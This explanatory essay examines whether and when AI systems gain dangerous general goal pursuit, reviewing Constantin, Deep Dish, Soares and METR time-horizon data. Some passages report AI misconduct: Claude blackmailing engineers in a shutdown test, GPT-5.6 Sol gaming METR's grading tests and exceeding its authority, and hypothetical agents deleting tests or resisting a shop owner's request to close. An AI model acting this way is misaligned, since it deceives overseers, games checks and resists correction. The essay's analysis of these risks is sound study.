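# General goal pursuit in AI: what capability would make it dangerous, and how soon

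## What it means for an AI system to pursue goals across varied situations

General goal pursuit, or general agency, is the ability to work towards an outcome across many kinds of situation, including unfamiliar ones. People have it, and dogs have a fair amount. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) has it, or soon will, is a central question in AI safety. A system without goals is dangerous mostly through the people who use it, but one that keeps working towards an outcome when its circumstances change could obstruct or injure people without anyone intending it. Some therefore argue that AI becomes a serious danger in its own right only once it has general agency. The writer Sarah Constantin argued in 2023 that AI research at the time was not close to producing it. Others reply that general agency is already arriving, or that AI could cause serious harm with much less.

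### Intelligence and agency

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems, and agency is the ability to act for the sake of an outcome. A pocket calculator solves arithmetic problems but doesn't act on the results. An amoeba can't do arithmetic, but it follows a chemical trail towards food and changes direction when the trail does. A plain chatbot is closer to the calculator because it answers and then waits, though it can handle a far wider range of problems. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code both solves hard problems and acts. When asked to fix a bug, it opens files, changes the code, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries something else.

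A system can be very good at one task without being able to handle varied situations, and the reverse is also possible. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* compares a cat with AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. AlphaZero beats every human at chess but can do nothing outside board games. The cat has limited reasoning ability but copes with a far wider range of situations.

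Computer scientists have never agreed on what an agent is. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions. The broadest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including a thermostat. Franklin and Graesser (1997) require an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda", while Wooldridge (1999) requires only that it meet the objectives it was designed for. Much of the current dispute over dangerous AI concerns the difference between an agent's own agenda and its design objectives.

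One workable definition of an agent is a system that chooses actions according to their expected effect on some outcome. A chess program that picks the move most likely to win qualifies, but a thermostat barely does, because it flips a switch at a set temperature without comparing possible actions. The definition does not require consciousness or feeling. Saying that a machine "wants" something is shorthand, which is useful when it helps people predict what the machine will do.

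### How a language model becomes an agent

Most of the AI agents now in the news are built on large language models, which are first trained to predict text and are not yet agents at that stage. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a model at that stage has no goal, because a goal-directed system prefers some outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would acquire a small one if its developers gave one category double weight in training.

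Developers then add goals in layers. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of good responses to requests, so that it does what a user asks when it might otherwise just continue the user's text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback pushes it towards answers that human raters like. Written instructions at the start of a session set its goal for that session. Even without the tuning, a model whose input includes a goal at every turn will produce roughly what a person with that goal would have written.

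The remaining ingredient is a scaffold, software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a description of the current state of things. The model writes an action in a format the software recognises. The software performs the action, for example in a web browser or a terminal, and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next action. A language model on its own only produces text, so it can act in the world only through this loop. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls the range of actions open to a system its affordances, and gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no way to act on the world. A scaffold supplies affordances, so it can turn a chatbot into an agent without any change to the model.

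Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade four systems on four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how much a system does without supervision. Efficacy combines how much the system can change its environment and how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity is how well it can break a large aim into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
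|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Both language models are now several generations old, but the pattern is still instructive. The one with tools and stronger reasoning rates one level higher on everything except generality. The car has more autonomy than either model but can do fewer kinds of things.

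General agency requires a goal that applies across many situations as well as a broad set of skills. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* calls a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in a diverse set of situations. AlphaZero's goal is to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position, which gives it nothing to do in other situations. A program that wanted to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, would look for people to play. The goal of making as many paper clips as possible is very productive, even though it sounds narrow, because almost anything might help or hinder it. A modern language model doing a small task has broad abilities but, for the moment, a goal that hardly uses them.

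### World models, goals and effort

To choose actions by their effects, an agent needs some way of predicting those effects. A world model is an internal representation that predicts how the environment changes, including in response to the agent's own actions. In Go, the world model is simply the rules, which programmers can supply in full in about a page of code. Nobody can write a complete model of a hospital or an office, so a system working there has to learn one. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, stress that such a model must carry causal information. Knowing that two things tend to occur together is not enough if the plan depends on what happens when the agent changes one of them.

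A world model alone, however accurate, gives an agent no reason to act. An old metaphor from the philosophy of action compares beliefs to a map and desires to destinations.

Then there is the matter of how hard a system tries. Goal-directedness is how far a system uses the abilities it has to bring about a particular outcome, and Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to put a number on it. In one of their tasks a model must build the tallest two-block tower it can from three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It may measure a block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy, with a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. The sensible course is to measure every block several times. The researchers first tested how accurately each model estimated a single block when that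 was its whole job. From those errors they simulated the towers that a builder of the same accuracy would achieve by using its skill to the full, and compared them with the towers the model actually built:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose that choosing at random gives towers of 15 centimetres on average, full use of the model's skill would give 17, and the model manages 16. It scores 0.5 because it achieved half of the possible improvement over random choice. A model that measures badly but makes the best use of its measurements scores 1, because the definition is meant to distinguish lacking an ability from not using it.

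Most of the eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested in the spring of 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when estimating heights was only one step in a larger task. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. Those scores are now too old to tell us much about current agents. The definition remains more useful, though it works only where a task splits cleanly into parts that researchers can test separately. It also assumes that the researchers know the goal because they set it.

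It is hard to work out a system's goal from the outside, and Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for doing so. They had a language model agent navigate a grid towards a goal, compared its behaviour with the best possible policy, and examined the model's internal representations. The internal evidence is needed because an agent might take a poor route either because it is lost or because it is not really heading for the goal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests to distinguish systems that merely appear to have a goal from systems with a mechanism that stores one and keeps it stable. The tests involve intervening on the system, since watching it may not be enough.

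### Agency as a set of traits

Everitt's measure concerns effort on one task and doesn't address what kind of goals a system could have. The most useful account of that is by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who breaks goal-directed agency into six traits, each a matter of degree.

Self-awareness means that the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A very sophisticated physics model might lack self-awareness entirely if it did not represent itself. Planning means considering many possible courses of action, including long ones. Consequentialism, used here more loosely than in moral philosophy, means choosing among those plans by the value of their results. A satnav does this to a small degree when it reroutes drivers around congestion. Scale means sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future. Coherence means that the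 whole system works towards the plan it judges best, which people often fail to do. Flexibility means being able to change the plan when circumstances change.

Ngo offers the list as a starting point and does not claim that it is exact. It is mainly useful for showing the many ways a system can be partly an agent. A question-answering system could be highly capable yet consider only plans for working out the answer. A coding agent could plan very well but have goals limited to one company's software. Scale deserves particular attention because resources and continued operation help with nearly any large and lasting goal (the thesis of instrumental convergence), but are of little use to an agent that aims only to fix one bug by noon. The content of the goal also matters. On Ngo's account, a highly agentic AI whose goal was to remain subordinate to people might never seek influence. High capability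 therefore does not entail large-scale goals, though whether it tends to lead to them in practice is contested.

### The two abilities in dispute

Much of the argument depends on two abilities that the list of traits does not single out. One is forming a self-set goal, meaning a goal that nobody assigned. Agents already routinely form sub-goals, which serve an end that came from a person. Chai and Railton describe an agent that is assigned to buy a cinema ticket and decides for itself to check the showtimes, read some reviews and consider what its user usually likes. In the July 2026 update of their paper, they still describe the end goals of AI systems as mostly chosen by the humans who operate them.

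Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve the top of their goal-complexity scale for systems that generate their own goals without limit, and none of their four examples reaches it. They also describe more general agents as able to set their own objectives. Generality and setting one's own goals are better treated separately, because a system could carry out assigned work in every field of human activity without ever originating a goal. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that a machine can derive new desires only from the ones it already has, so AlphaZero may come to "want" a certain pawn move but could never come to want paper clips. If that is right, a narrow agent cannot become a general one by itself. The argument is weaker for language models, because people give them new and sometimes very broad goals every day.

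The other ability is to keep the system's goals separate from its beliefs. An agent should revise its beliefs when they don't fit the world, but it tries to change the world to fit its goals. This requires goals that are about the world itself. A thermostat lacks such a goal because it responds only to its sensor reading. If sunlight warms the sensor, the thermostat will turn on the air conditioning even when the room is already cool.

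A system that learns from rewards could go wrong in the same way. For example, a coding agent might be trained with a score based on whether its programs pass their tests. If it learned to pursue working software, it will repair a failing program, but if it learned to pursue a passing score, it could just as well delete the test. The two kinds of agent might look identical for a long time.

A goal can also stop making sense when the concepts behind it change. A seventeenth-century doctor's goal of balancing a patient's humours lost its meaning once medicine abandoned the theory of humours, while a doctor who wanted the patient to get well could drop the theory and keep the goal. A change in a system's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world, is called an ontology shift.

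An agent could be able to pursue goals about the world without being able to set its own goals, or the reverse. A coding agent that really aims to produce working software has a goal about the world, but the goal came from its user. If a system instead pursued its own score on every task without being asked, it would have set its own goal, but that goal would concern only the score.

### Three questions in one

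Whether AI's pursuit of goals is a near-term danger depends on which capability would make it dangerous, whether existing systems have that capability, and, if they don't, when they will. The capability could be competence at long tasks, goals that refer to the world, self-set goals, or some mixture of these.

Two people can agree on every fact about a coding agent and still disagree about how dangerous it is, because one thinks an assigned goal is enough for serious harm and the other does not. More experiments on the agent will not settle that disagreement. A forecast date is also of little use until it is clear what is being forecast. Forecasters often give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but they do not all define it the same way.

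"Near-term" is best taken as within about ten years, roughly the span Constantin and her critics argued over. Counting from her essay gives 2033, and counting from the end of 2026 gives 2036, which is more useful for anyone deciding what to do now. A "practical problem" is one that gives a developer, a user or a government a reason to act differently within that time, by testing for it, holding back a product or writing a rule. Practical problems include harms short of catastrophe, such as an agent wiping a company's records to make an error message go away, as well as a small but credible chance of something far worse. They don't yet include risks that depend on a machine nobody has any idea how to build.

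## The case that general agency needs capabilities AI lacks

In 2023 Sarah Constantin thought that a dangerous AI was exactly that sort of machine, one that nobody knew how to build. Her essay *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* came out in April of that year ("doomer" is slang for someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone). Set out in steps, her argument goes like this:

1. An AI that is dangerous in its own right has to be an agent.
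2. An agent needs a world model, the ability to reason about what its own actions would cause, and goals that stay fixed when its ontology changes.
3. Mainstream AI research was not producing these abilities.
4. Agentic AGI was therefore probably more than ten years away.

Although she was a sceptic, she thought a true artificial agent was possible and accepted that aligning one (getting it to have the goals its makers intend) would be very hard. So her reassurance depends almost entirely on such an agent being a long way off.

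### Why the danger has to come from an agent

Constantin held that humans are so powerful and dangerous because they have agency, and that a machine without it would lack that kind of power. Many people far more worried about AI than she was share this premise. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* reduces the usual threat to two claims: transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) will be agentic, and such agentic systems will seek power. It adds that this is too simple, because both agency and power-seeking come in degrees. This also complicates Constantin's view, because if agency comes in degrees, AI could become more dangerous gradually, without the one big discovery she thought was missing.

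Constantin did think there was something distinct to discover. For example, someone fixing a gadget may try all the usual tricks on autopilot for a while, then stop, look at it differently and see that one part goes behind another, so the front has to come off first. She thought this switch was "qualitatively different" from trial and error.

One early critic replied that an AI doesn't need to start with a goal of its own, because it will pursue goals once a prompt calls for it. Another reader objected that a prompt can call for agency the model doesn't have, in which case the model will do the task badly. The critic answered that the model might already have the ability and only need the right prompt, and pointed out that ChatGPT acted a little like an agent when people asked it to make plans.

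Scaffolded agents have since shown that the critic was right about prompts, because a model with no goal of its own will readily work towards one that a user types in. But the other reader was also right that a prompt can only bring out abilities the model already has. The dispute therefore depends on Constantin's list of requirements.

### World models and causes

Constantin's first requirement was a world model. A system might learn which words tend to appear together without learning anything about the things they refer to, and she suspected that language models did roughly this.

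The critic who had raised the point about prompts agreed that AGI would need a world model but doubted that anyone would notice one appearing. A network with a world model might differ from one without it only in some of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and nobody could identify which weights mattered. The critic concluded that people should behave as if AGI were close, just as someone walking towards a cliff in the dark, without knowing how far away it is, should test the ground before each step.

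That is a good reason to run tests, which are cheap, but a much weaker reason for expensive precautions, because the same argument would have applied equally well in 1960. Researchers also know more than they did then, partly because theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model. Even some sceptics have dropped this part of the argument. One of them, who writes the blog Deep Dish and became interested in agency through Constantin's essay, wrote in 2025 that language models had to work out causality and models of the world to keep getting better at predicting text.

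Her next requirement was "counterfactual, causal reasoning" about the agent's own actions, which observation alone often can't supply. One reader who defended her gave the example of a cat batting at a toy that usually makes a noise when hit. Most swings miss, so the noise correlates with hits more closely than swinging does. A system that tracked only correlations might conclude that the noise causes the hit. The cat doesn't make this mistake, presumably because it can swing its paw and see what happens.

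Other readers wondered whether people are so good at this. The baseball player Mark Teixeira, for example, wore mismatched socks to games because he had done it once and things had gone better. But people can have the underlying skill even if they are bad at the explicit concept. They can catch a ball without being able to solve the equations that describe its flight, and a superstitious player still knows that swinging the bat moves the ball.

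The more practical reply was about data. Constantin expected little money to go into robots, which are the obvious way for a machine to learn by intervening in the world. One reader agreed but suggested video games, where everything a player does is an intervention and the result shows up on the screen. Developers had already trained AI on multiplayer games, and the data would only get cheaper. I think this is a good answer to the claim that machines had no way to get the right kind of experience, though it leaves open how much of what they learn in a game holds outside it.

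*Are LLMs on the Path to AGI* argues that experiments, not philosophy, should settle whether a language model can do what-if reasoning, since a calculator gets sums right without understanding mathematics. On this view, models already do this kind of reasoning, whether or not it counts as true understanding. But the paper also denies that the models of its day could really reason in novel situations, and general agency requires that ability. A model may correctly explain what would happen if someone cut a rope in a story and still misjudge what its own next command will do to an unfamiliar computer system.

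### The chess engine and the change of format

Readers were most impressed by the requirement that an agent's goal survive a change of ontology, meaning a change in how the agent represents the world. Constantin gave the example of a chess engine that has learned the game in only one format. She wrote that it could not, in general, transfer its knowledge to a different format. An engine that reads the board as 64 numbers, one for each square, could not interpret a photograph of the same position. A person who learned on a wooden board can play on a phone almost at once.

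The person keeps the skill and still tries to win. For the engine, winning is a certain pattern in the numbers, so without the numbers it has no goal. An AI that pursued a goal in the world would have to be more like the person, because information about the world comes in many formats and a system that keeps learning will sometimes replace its own concepts.

Critics answered that engineers can join separate models together. A vision network can find the pieces in the photograph and pass the position to the engine in the form it expects. A defender of Constantin objected that this is two AIs plus some connecting code, and that the engine itself still can't interpret a picture. Another reader replied that any agent would be the whole system. This reader compared specialised models to regions of a brain, and argued that no single neuron has a goal about the world either, since it only fires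 when stimulated.

I think the critics have the stronger argument. If a person has to write the connecting code, the combined system can handle only the formats that person anticipated, so it isn't general. But this limitation matters less now than it did in 2023, because a coding agent can write much of this code itself.

Critics also pointed out that language models could translate between pairs of languages for which their training data contained no direct translations, though nobody had written an adapter for the task. Both replies show that skills can transfer, but Constantin was also asking about goals. A system could recognise the position in the photograph and play it superbly if asked, yet contain nothing that counts as a continuing goal of winning the same game. Neither joined models nor translation addresses that problem, which has its own formal literature.

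### Who would make the missing discovery

Constantin based her forecast as much on how AI researchers behave as on what machines can do. She thought most researchers made quick, incremental improvements to deep neural networks because that brought professional success. A real agent would require an advance from "rare maverick dreamer types", theorists willing to work for years without recognition, which she didn't rule out. There would be few such people, and they tend to put their ideas in writing, so it should be possible to find them. Someone could then talk to each of them and persuade them not to push their ideas too hard, provided that supporters and opponents of AI were still on speaking terms.

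The reader who had suggested video games wasn't sure that machine learning would ever produce a system that could notice when its own concepts were mistaken. But this reader expected that over the following fifteen years investment would grow enormously, the smartest people in the world would be excited about AGI, and some of them would work on the problem Constantin thought everyone was ignoring.

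Another reader said the essay made them "pretty sad" because it disputed the wrong thing. Someone who believes that alignment is extremely hard and that AGI is far away still has plenty to worry about. The urgency depends on how the time until AGI compares with how long alignment will take. If AGI is thirty years off and alignment takes ten years of work, there is time to wait and see, but if alignment takes forty, the work is already late. Constantin's argument gives an estimate of the time until AGI, but not of the time alignment needs.

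Around the middle of 2024, in *Rethinking AI*, Constantin took back much of her original essay. She now expected the industry to create, sooner or later, minds "fully intelligent in every sense that we are". She had been wrong about robots, and wrote, "I feel a little silly about this." Figure AI had raised $675 million from investors including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, and another robotics company, Skild, had reportedly raised about $300 million. She had also been wrong about people with unusual ideas, who could clearly get money to try them. Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, had co-founded an AGI company. Finally, she had assumed that anyone insightful enough to build a superintelligence would see that it was a terrible idea, but she had since met people who seemed insightful and wanted to build one anyway.

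She thought her general mistake was to reason from how lazy and blinkered individual people are. When there is a huge amount of money for whoever builds the most powerful technology, the groups that are good at building it win.

This undermines the forecast more than the theory behind it, because Constantin's reasons for expecting a delay had mostly been about what researchers would choose to work on. She gave no new date. She still thought that a machine has to interact with the physical world to master it, and she was willing to bet that no drug would reach clinical trials without laboratory tests before the animal tests. She also still thought there was something special about agency, which people and other mammals clearly have and no AI model of 2024 did. She admitted that she didn't totally understand what it was, but it might include an awareness of one's own existence, which an AI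 might need before it could robustly protect itself or gather resources.

### Nothing at stake

Deep Dish argues in *Why I Am No Longer an AI Doomer* (2025) that language models lack any reason to act. This argument is in some ways stronger than Constantin's, because it still holds if language models turn out to have good world models.

Deep Dish treats being alive and being an agent as the same thing. Almost any rearrangement of an amoeba's molecules would break it, and the world is constantly rearranging molecules. Unlike a rock, which just wears away, an amoeba acts to hold itself together. Deep Dish equates agency with this resistance to falling apart.

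The mechanism comes from active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can reduce the error by changing the prediction, which is learning, or by changing the world until the prediction comes true. For example, the body "expects" blood pressure to stay within a certain range. If the pressure rises too high, the body relaxes the small blood vessels until it falls, rather than learning to expect high pressure. In this theory all purposeful action works the same way, driven by a set of variables that the organism must keep within limits or die.

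A language model has no such variables. Its errors have something like consequences during training, because they change its weights, but the weights are frozen afterwards. If the model then leaves a security hole in someone's program, it may apologise, but the mistake has no consequences for it. Deep Dish concludes that a model can act as an agent but can't want what it pretends to want, and that any agency it shows belongs to the people who designed and prompted it.

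Hundreds of people responded, and Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* answers the best responses. Several commenters argued that a drive to survive doesn't have to be built in, because a machine that only wanted paper clips would work out that it gets more of them if it stays switched on. The blogger accepts this reasoning for anything that is already an agent, but denies that a language model is one. Claude, Anthropic's model, had recently made news by blackmailing engineers in a test after they threatened to shut it down. On the blogger's account, the researchers had prompted Claude to play a part and it did, while countless other copies of Claude end every day without resisting.

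Others argued that evolution gave people agency because it was useful, so enough reinforcement learning on useful tasks should do the same for machines. One version of the argument relies on a theorem that for practically any function, there is a neural network that approximates it as closely as desired, so if a brain computes a function, some network could compute it too. Ben Chugg, a machine learning researcher whom the blogger consulted, replied that the theorem only guarantees that such a network exists. The network might have to be exponentially large, and nothing guarantees that the training methods in use would find it. The analogy with evolution doesn't depend on the theorem, so Chugg's reply doesn't answer it. The blogger objects to the analogy because reinforcement learning works best where success is clear and frequent, as in Go, and real life is seldom like that.

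Near the end of this exchange the blogger calls the whole idea "more like a strong hunch than anything else".

### Whether it matters if a machine really wants anything

The argument conflates two claims. The first is that a language model feels no hunger or fear, so nothing matters to it. The second is that a system with nothing at stake won't keep acting on the world to bring about an outcome. Deep Dish says that agency in a cell has nothing to do with consciousness, which suggests that its argument is meant to rest on the second claim, about behaviour. But much of the argument's appeal comes from the first, about inner life, because it seems so obvious that a chatbot doesn't care.

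Some philosophers link a machine's capabilities to whether it has feelings. Kyambadde (2023), in a doctoral thesis at the University of York, argues that felt experience is integral to the kind of autonomy that lets people solve unfamiliar problems, and that AGI research has largely ignored it. If so, machines without feelings will keep failing at unfamiliar problems, which can be tested. If machines start to succeed, either they have feelings or the theory is wrong, but the danger to people is the same in both cases. Feelings could therefore help explain what a machine can do, and they matter for how people ought to treat it, but researchers can estimate the danger from its behaviour.

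Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the same view of his own worries in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). When an audience asked whether it mattered to his case that AI systems might be truly self-aware or sentient, he said it was "not load-bearing at all". He is frightened because signs of awareness point to something complicated inside the system that nobody can fully explain or predict. Ali Afroz, a reader who wrote to Deep Dish, said the fear is of an AI that acts like a superintelligent agent, whether or not the goals are really its own. For example, an engineer who got a blackmail email from Claude would be in the same trouble even if Claude were only playing a role.

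The claim about behaviour is false in its general form. A homing missile has no variable it must defend to stay in existence, and it succeeds by blowing itself up, yet it corrects its course towards a moving target very well. Deep Dish lists three minimum requirements for an agent, and none of them mentions survival: a reward signal that stays on, a lasting state in which to pursue objectives, and some means of changing the world to bring it closer to those objectives. A coding agent working on a bug has the last of these, and its scaffold supplies a fair amount of the lasting state. The failing test works roughly as high blood pressure does in the body, because the agent keeps acting until the test passes. The agent lacks the permanent reward signal, since its weights don't change while it works. The blogger knew that companies were working on ways round such limits and complained that these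 were monstrously inefficient, but their efficiency can improve.

A stake does explain where an organism's goals come from. An amoeba, for example, looks for food without being told to. If the argument shows anything about language models, it shows that they are unlikely to set goals for themselves, which is a narrower conclusion than that they can't pursue goals at all. How reassuring this is depends on how much harm a model could do while pursuing a goal it was assigned.

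A serious worry remains that models only imitate competence, like an actor who has played a surgeon for years and can look convincing until a patient needs something that isn't in the script. Deep Dish expects models to fail this way wherever predicting text differs from predicting reality. In 2025 the evidence was mixed. Agents could match people on programming tasks of about an hour at least half the time, but they still had trouble ordering a burrito and did worse on messier tasks. The blogger acknowledged that they were also getting better at the messy tasks. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, likewise counts being "unagentic" among AI's remaining limitations, along with confusion and a tendency to make things up, and he thinks the measurements suggest improvement. If the gap between imitation and the real thing were unbridgeable, progress ought to have stopped at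 a level that training couldn't get past.

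## The case that goal pursuit comes with competence at long tasks

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that AI agents couldn't get much better at long tasks without also coming to pursue goals. He was replying to people who had noticed that language models did impressive things without appearing to want anything, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-driven agents would change their minds. He pointed out that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as new kinds of big engineering projects, and considered this "more-or-less the same fact" as their not appearing to want anything. Agents have kept improving at long tasks since then.

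Long tasks in the real world run into unexpected obstacles. To finish one, a system has to notice each obstacle, find a way round it and return to its original target. A system that switched to a new target each time would seldom finish. So a system that reliably completes long tasks will keep working towards some target despite obstacles, which Soares calls wanting the target "in the behaviorist sense". He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself back in. Soares is describing only behaviour and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system, so Deep Dish's point that a language model has nothing at stake doesn't affect his definition.

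Steering matters more the longer the task is. If a task contains n obstacles and an agent recovers from each one with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of finishing is pⁿ. An agent that recovers 95% of the time has about a 77% chance of getting past five obstacles, but only about a 13% chance of getting past forty. To get past forty in half of its attempts, it has to recover from each one more than 98% of the time.

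### A month running a shop

Suppose the owner of a small online tea shop hands it to an AI agent for June, with $2,000 in the bank and instructions to make a profit. An ordinary script could do most of the work by following fixed rules. The agent prints address labels, tells customers when their parcels will arrive, and orders more Assam when fewer than twenty tins are left.

On 6 June the Assam supplier stops answering emails. No rule covers this, so the agent has to realise that the silence threatens the month's profit and find another supplier. On 13 June an advertising site suspends the shop's account by mistake. The agent appeals and, since the appeal may take a week, writes to previous customers in the meantime. On 20 June bad reviews arrive because the new supplier's tea is stale, a problem created by the agent's solution to the first one. At any of these points, an agent without a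 steady goal could start doing something that looked sensible but had little to do with profit, such as spending the rest of June emailing the advertising site.

On 27 June the owner writes that she has had enough and wants to close the shop. An agent that had been aiming at what she wants would close it, but one that had been aiming at June's profit figure would have a reason to talk her out of it or leave her message unread until July. The two agents might have behaved identically until that day. Soares describes a system that is good at long tasks as one that removes obstacles to its plans, and for such a system a person trying to switch it off is another obstacle.

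### Targets the trainers didn't choose

Soares also claims that the target doesn't have to be the one the trainers had in mind, though he admits he gives even less argument for this. Evolution selected early humans for leaving many descendants, but they came to want good food, warm nights and the admiration of friends, which in those conditions usually led to descendants. The difference became obvious when people invented contraception. Soares expects trained AI systems to end up with a similar mix of aims that happened to go along with success in training.

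METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found something similar when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model overcame obstacles with great skill, but it did so to get a passing score rather than to produce working software. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, though METR also thinks that the wording of prompts affects how often models cheat.

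OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did better on a related test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authority. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after a known incident, and one such test can't establish that Astra has the right target in general. But Astra is the more capable model, so the result suggests that how well a system pursues a target can change separately from which target it pursues.

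Soares calls the link between long tasks and wanting almost a tautology, and some readers of his essay objected to it for that reason. One asked him to name a task that no AI could do without wanting things, since otherwise it was hard to see what evidence could count against him. Another compared language models to autopilots, which have flown planes for increasingly long periods in increasingly varied conditions without anyone concluding that they had goals. Duration alone clearly isn't what counts, since an autopilot on a twelve-hour flight mostly meets problems that its designers listed in advance, while the tea agent meets its problems for the first time. Others replied that an agent could complete a long task as a series of short ones, with no goal that outlasts each step.

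### Why developers build agents

Even if AI could do long tasks without pursuing goals, companies would have a reason to build systems that pursue them. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents are worth more than passive tools, so developers will build them. If a tool recommends a new Assam supplier to the owner of a tea shop, she still has to read the recommendation, place the order and come back with the next question. If the shop requires 600 small decisions in a month and she takes two minutes over each, she will spend 20 hours on work she had hoped to hand over.

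One reader of Soares thought it fairly unimportant whether wanting comes with competence at long tasks, because agency is useful and not very hard to add, so people will quickly "agentize" any system that answers questions. Another reader expected people to use reinforcement learning to make their personal agents pursue goals more strongly, once early adopters had visibly gained from it.

Companies now sell agents on this basis. OpenAI tells customers they can delegate tasks to GPT-6 Astra with more confidence in its judgement. The company's examples include filling in a US tax form, looking for an apartment, and installing software while handling any problems that appear on screen. This is hard to reconcile with Constantin's expectation in 2023 that hardly anyone would work on agency.

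A shop owner will pay more for an agent that can run the shop unattended, but not for one that keeps it open against her wishes. Companies have good reason to fix such faults when customers notice them, but much less reason to look for the ones customers miss.

### How long the tasks have become

Soares was writing when AI was still poor at long tasks. The usual measure of progress since then is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that has roughly this form:

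p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

The parts of a long task, in this sense, depend on each other, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a long task. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This is close to what Soares had in mind.

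*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, could complete tasks that take human experts about 50 minutes, with a 50% success rate. Later models can complete much longer tasks.

| Model | Date of figure | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
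| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about one work week |

The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes it from a report in The Information on METR's latest update. If a work week is 40 hours, the record grew by a factor of 48 in twenty months, doubling every 3.6 months, which is also the rate Faisal gives. From 2019 to 2025 the record had doubled about every seven months, which implied a record somewhat below 20 hours at the end of 2026. In early 2026, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made only a month before already felt much too conservative.

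Another early 2026 analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, had also reported the faster rate. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, arguing that companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. By November there was no sign of a slowdown.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR's 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warned that its tasks at the time could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, METR (2026) had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a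 40-hour horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure.

Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The models in the table had all passed that easier range, so it can't explain their progress.

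### Reliability and range

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that the tasks cover a narrow range, mostly software. Work such as bookkeeping requires much higher reliability.

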